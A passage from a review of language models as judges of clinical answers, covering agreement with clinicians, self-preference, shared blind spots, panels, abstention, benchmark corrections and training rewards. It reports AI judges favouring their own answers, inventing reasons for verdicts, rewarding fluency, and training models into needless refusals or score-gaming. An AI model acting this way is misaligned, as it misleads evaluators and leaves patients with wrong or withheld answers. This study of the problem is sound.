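A judge also needs to be checked again when it is used in a new language. In a study by Williams and colleagues, the gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' was 0.24 points wider in Kinyarwanda than in English. The gap for GPT-5 was 0.12 points wider, but the gap for GPT-OSS was 0.13 points narrower.

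Repeated checks cost much less than having clinicians grade every response. In Rwanda, grading a response cost $9.17 with a clinician and about $0.12 with Claude. At the clinicians' rate, two clinicians could grade a new sample of 200 responses for about $3,700.

### Law, dietetics and mental health

Much less evidence exists outside general medicine, and some of it does not use expert graders. For example, the raters in *Beyond Case Law* were not practising lawyers, and they had the official answers. The judge agreed with the raters 88.3% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

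The questions came from people who had written to South Korea's National Fire Agency. One asked whether an open corridor counts towards a building's floor area when deciding if a storey is legally "windowless", which can affect whether it needs sprinklers. The fire-safety decree refers to a definition in building law, which measures floor area from the centre lines of the walls. A lawyer without the official answer would have to find and apply that definition, but a rater who has the answer only needs to check whether the response applies the same rule. The 88.3% is therefore weak evidence that the judge would agree with lawyers about the law.

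The legal study cited in *SoK* used attorneys, but its answers differed in quality by design, which makes them easier to rank. Legal references also go out of date. For example, South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and models trained on older text may still apply the old one.

The best-known study in dietetics and mental health is *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski et al., 2024). Registered dietitians and clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers in their own fields, and language-model judges made the same choice 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Random choices would match about half the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to how they would perform.

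MedExpert is newer and includes questions on young adults' mental health as well as prenatal care. The best judge scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. But that score combines the two specialties and covers only omissions, so a judge might do better at spotting false or harmful statements about mental health.

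## Errors that a good agreement score hides

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models. Clinicians pass 70 answers from each, and the judge agrees with the clinicians on 176 of the 200, or 88%. If the judge's false acceptances and false rejections balance out for each model, both models still score 70. But if all 24 errors are wrong answers from the first model that the judge passed, the first model scores 94 and the second 70, even though agreement is still 88%.

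Errors can accumulate when the judge grades its own answers, or when the judge and the answerer lack the same knowledge. A judge can also reach the right verdict for a reason it made up, and comparing verdicts will not detect this.

### Self-preference

A judge that gives its own answers high grades may simply have written good answers. Philipp and colleagues allowed for this in MedQADE by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers. For each answer the judge had written, they counted its verdict as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", then subtracted the average verdict of judges from other model families:

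self-preference = mean of [judge's verdict − mean verdict of outside judges]

In this invented example, a judge and three outside judges grade four answers that the judge wrote.

| Answer | Judge | Outside judges | Outside mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

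The average difference is +0.33, so the judge passed its own answers 33 percentage points more often than the outside judges did.

On the real data, four of the five models graded their own answers more generously than outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points, while Qwen3-4B graded its own 4.4 points more harshly. Philipp and colleagues also tested judges on answers from another model in the same family, such as Gemma 3 27B grading Gemma 3 4B. In five of these six comparisons, the judge was more generous than outside judges, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points more harshly. None of the eleven confidence intervals included zero. Effects this large could change a ranking, since the physicians' marks put the two best answerers only 9.4 points apart.

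However, this measure also picks up general leniency. If the judge in the example passed other models' answers 33 points more often than the outside judges did, it would be equally lenient with everyone and have no preference for itself. If that figure were 20 points, subtracting it would leave a self-preference of 13 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar correction with a regression that allows for differences between judges and compares the judge's scores with those of an independent grader, such as a human expert. Philipp and colleagues do not subtract general leniency, so it may account for some of the 7.9 to 16.3 points. Qwen3-4B may likewise be strict with everyone.

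The outside judges also make mistakes, and for most of the models these judges included Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, the two that agreed least with the physicians. A more direct test is to use the physicians' marks to compare how often a judge passes its own wrong answers with how often it passes other models' wrong answers.

Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three much stronger judges. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered the cases in four of the GRAND-ROUNDS tasks, then graded all three sets of answers. Each task therefore has a three-by-three grid of average scores, with a row for each judge and a column for each answerer. Scores are higher across a lenient judge's row and down a good answerer's column, so a judge shows self-preference only if it scores itself higher than its row and column would predict.

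This result is reassuring, but the test is coarse. One of the four tasks had only six cases, and an average can't show whether a judge is especially lenient when grading its own wrong answers. The result also doesn't show that later models grade their own answers fairly. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly in the survey of clinical tools by Feng and colleagues.

A judge could also favour machine-written answers in general. To check this, Buckley and colleagues trained a second version of PrecepTron for the Landmark cases, using only human-written answers. They compared the two versions' scores and found no evidence that the original had learned to reward an AI style of writing.

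### Deserved and harmful preference

Sometimes a judge prefers its own answer because it is the right one. Chen and colleagues, who had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven others, separated deserved from harmful preference by using questions with checkable answers. From the pairs with exactly one right answer, they calculated two rates:

- Deserved share: when the judge preferred its own answer, how often that answer was the right one.
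- Harmful rate: when the judge's own answer was the wrong one, how often the judge preferred it anyway.

A judge can have both a high deserved share and a high harmful rate. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge prefers it in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Its deserved share, the fraction of its preferences for its own answer that are correct, is 88 out of 96, or 92%. Its harmful rate, the fraction of pairs with a wrong answer of its own in which it still prefers that answer, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

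Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model, had a deserved share of about 97% in mathematics, 84% in general knowledge and 85% in programming. Its harmful rate was 86% in mathematics, 73% in general knowledge and 63% in programming. The 86% is an average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against the five weakest, but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so the 100% figures come from very few problems. The published percentages imply no more than three such problems for Gemma 2 2B.

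In general knowledge, the harmful rate ranged from 21% against GPT-4o to 100% against Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen's own answer was wrong in all of these pairs, so the difference must be related to the opponent or the questions. A very small model may reach the right answer with a poor explanation, and the judge may be rejecting the explanation rather than favouring its own answer.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful preference. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B's harmful rate fell from 71% to 56% when it reasoned step by step, and a version trained for long reasoning had a rate of 35%. In general knowledge, the rates were 76%, 57% and 56%, so long reasoning was almost no better than step-by-step reasoning. The long-reasoning version wrote its own answers, so it was not judging exactly the same mistakes.

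### Is it really a preference for itself?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a judge often picks its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A judge that cannot solve a question may choose almost at random, and so sometimes pick its own answer.

Their test for self-preference has two steps. In the wasp sting example, a judge that had recommended an antihistamine would first compare its own answer with a correct one that names epinephrine. It would then compare another model's wrong answer with the same correct one. Self-preference is how much more the judge favors its own wrong answer than the other model's.

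Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with this control. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 percentage points lower than the average it gave other models' wrong answers.

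Some self-preference remained. On a set of open-ended requests, it was 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, 11.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B. This might not come from a judge recognising its own work. The judge's own wrong answer contains a mistake that the judge is prone to make, whereas another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake that the judge can spot. A stricter control would use another model's answer with the same mistake.

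Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also change the grade. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer, in which models made selections and then scored them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges could not see who had made a selection. Judges gave a selection a higher score when it was labelled as their own and a lower score when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. Evaluators should therefore remove anything from the prompt that suggests who wrote an answer. Labels probably do not explain the MedQADE results, because those judges received only the question, the reference and the five answers.

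*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test for this bias that needs no human grades, because it compares answers that other models have scored as equal in quality. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. In medicine, the scoring models may share the judge's gaps in medical knowledge and rate a dangerous answer as highly as a safe one.

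### Gaps that judges share with answerers

A judge that doesn't favour its own output may still accept a mistake it would have made, as in the earlier antihistamine example. Li and colleagues warn that models from the same family often share training data and gaps in knowledge. A GPT judge may therefore give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because it cannot recognise the errors. The same-family results in MedQADE fit this explanation, but they fit self-preference equally well.

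A judge could agree closely with clinicians on answers from other model families but pass many more wrong answers from its own. This is another reason to include every answerer in a validation study.

One remedy is to have judges from different developers vote on each answer. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people.

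Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

A panel of k judges gives the equivalent of k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges give nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and one vote if they all err on exactly the same items (φ = 1). The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

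The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best single judge was right more often than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7% on one and 91.2% against 88.7% on the other. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them.

The test items were about language rather than medicine, and Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about. A doubtful label makes all the judges wrong at once, which raises the correlation between their errors. Still, people gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets, so ambiguous items don't fully explain the result.

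Combining judges has not helped much in medicine either. The five-judge panel on MedQADE had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.057 to +0.058. Philipp and colleagues chose the panel from 64 combinations using the same 200 questions they tested it on, which should have inflated its kappa. The other four judges were weaker and could outvote Gemini when it was right, so shared errors may not be the only reason for the small gain.

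Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of their three commercial judges. On the Landmark cases, the average was accurate for 44% of answers, compared with 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, probably because the two harsher judges pulled the scores down. On the published cases, the average was accurate for 83%, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges was not significantly better than the best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers.

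Li and colleagues are more positive about panels. Some of the highest agreement with experts in the studies they reviewed came from panels, including a four-model panel that agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 500 samples. But those panels graded different material from the single judges, and used well-defined criteria, so the panel may not be the reason for the high agreement. A panel protects against one judge's biases, such as a preference for answers from its own model family, but it cannot correct an error that most of its members make, such as the demographic bias that all five judges missed in Rwanda.

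### Judges that never decline to answer

MedQADE's graders could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The physicians used this option more on harder questions, but most of the models hardly used it. The table groups the questions by how difficult the physicians found them.

| Grader | Easiest | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
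| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most closely with the physicians, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B abstained more often, but Qwen3-4B abstained most often on the easiest questions.

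Agreement scores leave out abstentions, so the physicians' kappa covers only the answers they felt able to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash also had to judge the difficult ones. That makes Gemini's nearly equal kappa slightly more impressive, but it also means that its doubtful verdicts are not flagged for a physician to check.

The comparison with physicians is not entirely fair. A neurologist may have good reason to abstain on a question about pregnancy, whereas a language model has no specialty. The physicians' abstention rates also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 7.5% to 41.3% of answers on the hardest questions. Philipp and colleagues point out that abstaining helps only if judges do it on answers they would otherwise have misjudged.

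Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 100 answers and refers 20 of the 100 to a physician. If those 20 include 10 of its 15 errors, it is right on 75 of the remaining 80, or 94%. If it picks the 20 at random, they will typically include 3 errors, and it will be right on 85% of the rest.

Asking a model how confident it is may not identify the right 20. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 multiple-choice licensing-exam questions from five specialties, each in its original wording and two paraphrases, for a total of 1,965. The models also stated their confidence in each option. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

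| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| OpenBioLLM | 59.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Even the largest gap, 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B, is small compared with how much that model's confidence varied from question to question. OpenBioLLM, the medically trained Llama model, was slightly more confident when wrong than when right. Weaker models tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were answering questions rather than judging answers, so current judges may do better.

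Huang and colleagues improved their tuned judges' results by sending the less confident half of the verdicts to GPT-4. But this leaves confident errors unchecked, and a second model may miss them even if it does check them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 83 answers on which a cheaper model, Jev, was confidently wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models matched Jev's wrong verdict. A hospital that refers less confident verdicts to physicians should therefore also have them check a random sample of the confident ones.

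### A right verdict with an invented reason

Suppose a judge fails the antihistamine answer to the wasp-sting question because "it does not mention a corticosteroid". The verdict is right, so a validation study would count it as agreement. But the answer does mention a corticosteroid, and it should fail because it leaves out epinephrine.

In their review, Li and colleagues use the term "evaluation hallucination" for errors in which a judge misdescribes an answer, fabricates flaws or changes the task. In a study of clinical trial design, a judge built on GPT-4o had to check how an answer had matched items to each other, but it changed the matching problem and solved the new one instead. Judges of clinical summaries were also unreliable at detecting invented facts. A judge is no longer an independent check when both it and the answerer invent things.

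Judges can also reward the wrong qualities. Li and colleagues report that some judges mistook fluent writing for accuracy, clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for expertise. On clinical summaries, some of their scores correlated less closely with experts' ratings than did BERTScore, an older automatic measure that compares meanings. If the fluent answers in a validation set are usually the accurate ones, a judge that rewards fluency will still agree well with clinicians.

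Changing a detail in an answer can show whether the judge is checking it. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on altered ones. Someone who tested only the originals would have concluded that it was a good judge.

Evaluators can test the judge's reasons by requiring it to quote the words it objects to. A text search then finds invented quotations without expert help. The search can't check a claim that the answer omits something, or show whether a real quotation is medically wrong, so a clinician still has to read a sample of the reasons.

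### Tests to run before relying on a judge

Buckley and colleagues advise anyone deploying a clinical judge to read some of its output and check whether the judge favours longer answers, AI-written answers or answers from its own model family. The table adds tests for the other errors and lists the data each test needs.

| Test | What to do | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference, without experts | Compare the judge's pass rate with that of outside judges, first on its own answers and then on other models' answers. Subtract the second difference from the first. | Answers from the judge's model and several others; verdicts from judges in other families |
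| Self-preference, with experts | Compare how often the judge passes its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers. Repeat for its model family. | Expert-graded wrong answers from each group, of similar difficulty |
| Preference or uncertainty | In pairwise judging, replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. | An answer key; a right answer and two wrong ones for each question |
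| Effect of labels | Grade the same answers with no label, labelled as the judge's own and labelled as another model's. | Any set of answers; no expert grades |
| Length and style | Compare the judge's scores for long and short answers, and for human and AI answers, that experts graded equally. | Expert-graded answers that vary in length and authorship |
| Shared gaps | Calculate the correlation between judges' errors and the number of effective votes. Read the wrong answers that every judge passed. | Verdicts from all the judges on the same expert-graded answers, including some from their own families |
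| Abstention | Set aside the judge's least confident verdicts and see whether accuracy on the rest improves. | Expert-graded answers, both easy and hard; a confidence score for each verdict |
| Altered answers | Change one important fact, such as a dose, and see whether the verdict changes. | Answers that experts have passed; altered versions that a clinician has confirmed are wrong |
| Invented reasons | Search each answer for the words the judge quotes, then have a clinician assess a sample of the reasons. | The judge's written reasons, including those for verdicts that matched the experts' |

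Comparing false acceptance rates requires many wrong answers. An evaluator needs about 290 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30%.

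## Using model grades in benchmarks, training and clinical review

A judge's errors can put the wrong model at the top of a benchmark. If its grades are used to train a model or to decide which answers reach patients, those errors can also change what people are told.

### How judge errors change benchmark scores

Suppose a benchmark uses a judge that passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly scores 82%, because right answers that pass make up 76% of all its answers and wrong answers that pass make up another 6%. A model that answers 60% correctly scores 69%, from 57% and 12%. The benchmark therefore shows a gap of 13 points between the models when the real gap is 20.

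Someone who knows the judge's error rates can undo this distortion:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − false-acceptance rate) / (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

The judge passes 95% of right answers (the true-acceptance rate) and 30% of wrong answers (the false-acceptance rate). The formula gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80 for the first model and (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60 for the second.

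Now suppose that the second model's mistakes are more convincing, and the judge passes 75% of them. The model then scores 57% + 30% = 87%, higher than the first. Correcting its score with the old false-acceptance rate of 30% raises it slightly further, to 88%. Only the model's own rate gives its true accuracy, (0.87 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.60. Evaluators therefore need to know the judge's error rates for each answerer.

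Differences this large do occur. The mathematics judge described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of a much stronger model's. That judge would exaggerate the stronger model's lead.

### Estimating accuracy from a few expert grades

Experts have to grade some of the answers to measure the judge's error rates. Suppose clinicians grade 100 of the second model's answers and find 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge grades thousands more with its original error rates. The clinicians' grades alone give an accuracy of 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The correction formula's estimate is no more precise, because 40 wrong answers give only a rough estimate of the false-acceptance rate.

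Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe methods that estimate a model's accuracy more precisely from the same grades. The correction formula uses the clinicians' grades only to measure the judge's errors, but maximum likelihood also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy. It finds the accuracy and the two error rates that make all the observed grades, from clinicians and judge, most probable. By the paper's large-sample formula, this would reduce the margin in the example to about 7 points.

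More verdicts from the same judge cannot reduce the margin much further. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then n expert grades combined with unlimited judge verdicts are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades on their own. In the example, ρ is 0.69, so the clinicians' 100 grades are worth about 190.

Shen and colleagues' own method, constrained maximum likelihood, also limits the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the expert-graded sample. For instance, if the judge caught 28 of the 40 wrong answers, the method would assume that the judge's true rate of catching wrong answers is between about 61% and 77%. This makes the estimate less variable but can bias it slightly if the true rate is outside that range.

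In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as collecting roughly 10% more expert grades would. A version that estimates separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident verdicts reduced the error by up to about 30%. That version may help less in medicine if judges there are like the models in the licensing-exam study, which were as confident when wrong as when right.

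The accuracy of the limits depends on the small sample they come from. When most answers are correct, the judge's false-rejection rate matters most. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a small error in the assumed false-rejection rate shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in the assumed rate of catching wrong answers. The method also assumes that every answer comes from the same model, so benchmarking ten models requires ten expert-graded samples.

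### Medical benchmarks in practice

MedHELM, a benchmark that compares models on a range of clinical tasks, uses a panel of models as judges. The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues reports that the panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The comparison may favour the panel, because combining the models' scores cancels some of the random error.

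Agreement of 0.47 is too low to rely on the score of any single answer. A model's average over many answers could still be accurate, but the agreement figure alone can't show whether the panel scores some models too high relative to others.

In benchmarks that compare answers in pairs, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In the German hospital audit, Pakull and colleagues showed judges each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Depending on the judge, 17% to 34% of the verdicts changed. MedGemma-27B agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The researchers conclude that the judges favoured machine-written text, but a preference for whichever summary appears first could also explain most of the changed verdicts. Benchmarks should therefore show each pair in both orders.

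Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, validated their judge one criterion at a time. In their benchmark, a model plays several specialists who discuss a difficult published case and write a joint second opinion. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scores each opinion from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers used a program to rewrite the judge's instructions for each criterion, kept the version that produced scores closest to the physicians', and tested it on other cases. The table shows the average difference between the judge's and physicians' scores, in points.

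| Criterion | Best initial instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Use of the patient's data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Choice of the main problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The judge came fairly close to the physicians on management plans but was off by more than a point on safety. On the final conclusion, its average error was 1.67 points. Giving every report the same score would have been more accurate, because at least one of the scores 1 and 2 would be off by no more than 1.5 points on average, whatever scores the physicians gave. The published errors seem to include a penalty for missing scores, which may explain part of the 1.67. The exact values also suggest that each error is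 based on only six or nine physician ratings, although the researchers had set aside 30 cases for validation.

Bokov and colleagues then used the judge to rank eight models on 190 new cases. GPT-5.6-Sol came first, with an average of 2.77 for its structured final reports. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge itself, came second with 2.57, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 2.53. The researchers acknowledge that self-preference may have helped GPT-OSS-120B. The physicians had graded only reports written jointly by four models, two of which were in the ranking. The judge's error rates for the other six, including GPT-5.6-Sol, are therefore unknown.

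A more direct test of a judge for benchmark use is whether its grades lead to the same conclusions as experts' grades. PrecepTron's grades did for five published studies.

### When verdicts become training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Li and colleagues found that three of 49 healthcare studies used judges in training. They warn that training could reinforce errors that the judge and the model share, and that a model could learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. They do not measure either effect.

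Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured what models learn from a judge, using general-knowledge rather than medical questions. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to give a short answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored half a point and a rejected answer scored nothing, so answering raised a model's expected score only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

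One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, normally accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained with it learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the answers. At that setting it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12. On questions outside the training set, the trained model said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. It still named the capitals of almost all present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused,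 so it had not forgotten the answers.

Yue and Vance tested whether those few verdicts caused the refusals by copying another strict judge's verdicts and changing only the ones on the 12 correct answers. The table shows how often the trained model then refused former-state capitals it had known.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals refused on new questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
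| 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 97% |

The problem was not visible in overall scores. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict but random rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges made the same mistake about former states. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the two trained models refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

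Judges' knowledge of individual answers, by contrast, hardly carried over to new questions. A model rewarded for a wrong answer tended to repeat it only on that question. Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly. Training with an answer key or with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training without outside knowledge. Yue and Vance explain that the judge is absent when the model answers a new question, so the model can rely only on its own confidence and what it has learned about that kind of question.

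If the same thing happens in medicine, a strict judge that marks down correct answers about children's doses could train a model to refuse such questions even when it could give the right dose. A single grading error could also matter, because patients and clinicians often ask the same questions. A model wrongly rewarded for recommending an antihistamine for a severe reaction to a wasp sting might repeat that advice whenever someone asks. But Yue and Vance tested short factual answers from small models, and their one test of a different kind of task was inconclusive.

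They recommend two checks. Before training, developers should have the judge grade answers that the model gives consistently, or that an audit has found to be right, and count how many it rejects for each kind of question. After training, developers should count the model's refusals for each kind of question. A hospital could group the questions by specialty, patient group or type of decision.

Giving the judge a reference answer also prevented the problem, and neither trained model refused to name any capital it had known. Where no reference exists, Yue and Vance suggest using the model's own most common answer. They sampled 32 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this worked about as well as an answer key, and the models refused to name just 9% and 11% of the capitals.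 It worked less well when a model was often confidently wrong, which would be a serious weakness in medicine.

### Dividing clinical review between judge and clinicians

In clinical review, a grade determines what happens to an individual answer, so errors do not cancel out. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 answers to patients' questions, 100 of them wrong. A judge with the error rates from the first benchmark example would flag 70 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. The table compares four ways of dividing the work, assuming that clinicians never make mistakes.

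| Who reviews the answers | Answers clinicians read | Wrong answers sent to patients | Right answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Judge first, then clinicians on all flagged answers | 115 | 30 | 0 |
| Clinicians alone, on a random 115 answers | 115 | 88 or 89 | 0 |
| Judge first, then clinicians on all flagged answers and a random 115 of the rest | 230 | about 26 | 0 |

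Clinicians who read the flagged answers will recover the 45 right answers that the judge would have blocked, but they will never see the 30 wrong answers that it passed. Those may include the errors that the judge would have made itself. The judge is also unlikely to refer uncertain cases to clinicians, since most of the judges in MedQADE almost never abstained.

A random sample of the answers the judge passed catches few of the wrong ones, but it can reveal errors that the judge never flags. In the example, a sample of 115 of the 885 passed answers would include about four of the 30 wrong ones. Clinicians could learn from these what kind of error the judge misses, but they would have only a rough idea of how many there are. If they found four, the true number among the passed answers could be from roughly 10 to 75. They could narrow this range by continuing to sample every month, and could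 sample more heavily from topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

The most sensitive judge in the German audit missed 10% of the serious errors in patient letters (95% interval 5% to 18%). When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, its verdicts differed on about 10% of the texts. A version of the same model trained to reason at length missed 38% of the errors. Pakull and colleagues consider the best judges suitable for choosing texts for clinicians to review, but not for working unsupervised. Their usefulness for choosing texts depends on the type of error, since judges saved clinicians almost no work in the study of harmful omissions.

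Clinicians may also trust a model judge too much. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI showed visual explanations. Clinicians who review a judge's grades should therefore grade each answer themselves before they see the judge's grade.

### Matching the checks to the risk

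Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that requires stricter checks as the risk to patients rises. The table shows some of its requirements.

| Risk | Example | Maximum error rate | Expert validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Research and education | 30% | Panel at one site | Fix the model version and record dates |
| Moderate | Checking clinical documents, with a person verifying the result | 10% | Specialists from several sites | Recalibrate every quarter |
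| High | Triage or medication safety alerts | 5% | Several institutions, with replication | Monitor continuously, using fixed test cases |

The framework also calls for an alert if results on fixed test cases change by more than 5%, and for a formal review if people overrule the judge more than 15% of the time. For moderate and high risks, it recommends panels of judges from different model families.

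Li and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum error rates are provisional. Results from earlier studies show that these limits are hard to meet. The Mayo Clinic judge gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 85 of 1,285 exchanges, or 6.6%, which meets the limit for moderate risk but not for high risk. In MedQADE, the average physician disagreed with the majority of the other nine on 11.7% of answers, so the average physician would exceed the moderate limit. A single error rate also counts rejecting a good answer the same as accepting a dangerous one. A hospital would do better to set separate limits for false acceptances and false rejections, and to compare both with clinicians' own rates.

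The limits apply to the whole system, which can be less accurate than any judge in it. Li and colleagues give the example of three judges that check a discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. This risk falls when the judges tend to make mistakes on the same summaries, because the errors are then concentrated in fewer summaries. Li and colleagues say that it rises, but the formula in their review gives 19% for a correlation of 0.6.

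Shared errors weaken a majority vote, as they did in the nine-judge panel described earlier. In the review's example, three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. Their majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors were independent and about 11% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The 15% is an assumption that Li and colleagues base on agreement scores, which are not error rates.

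### What the FDA has said

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and colleagues, 2025), whose corresponding author is at the FDA, treats evaluation by models as one of three main approaches, alongside benchmarks and human evaluation.

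The FDA raised the subject again in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper proposes that the experts who grade a device's test answers should be independent of both the company seeking approval and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

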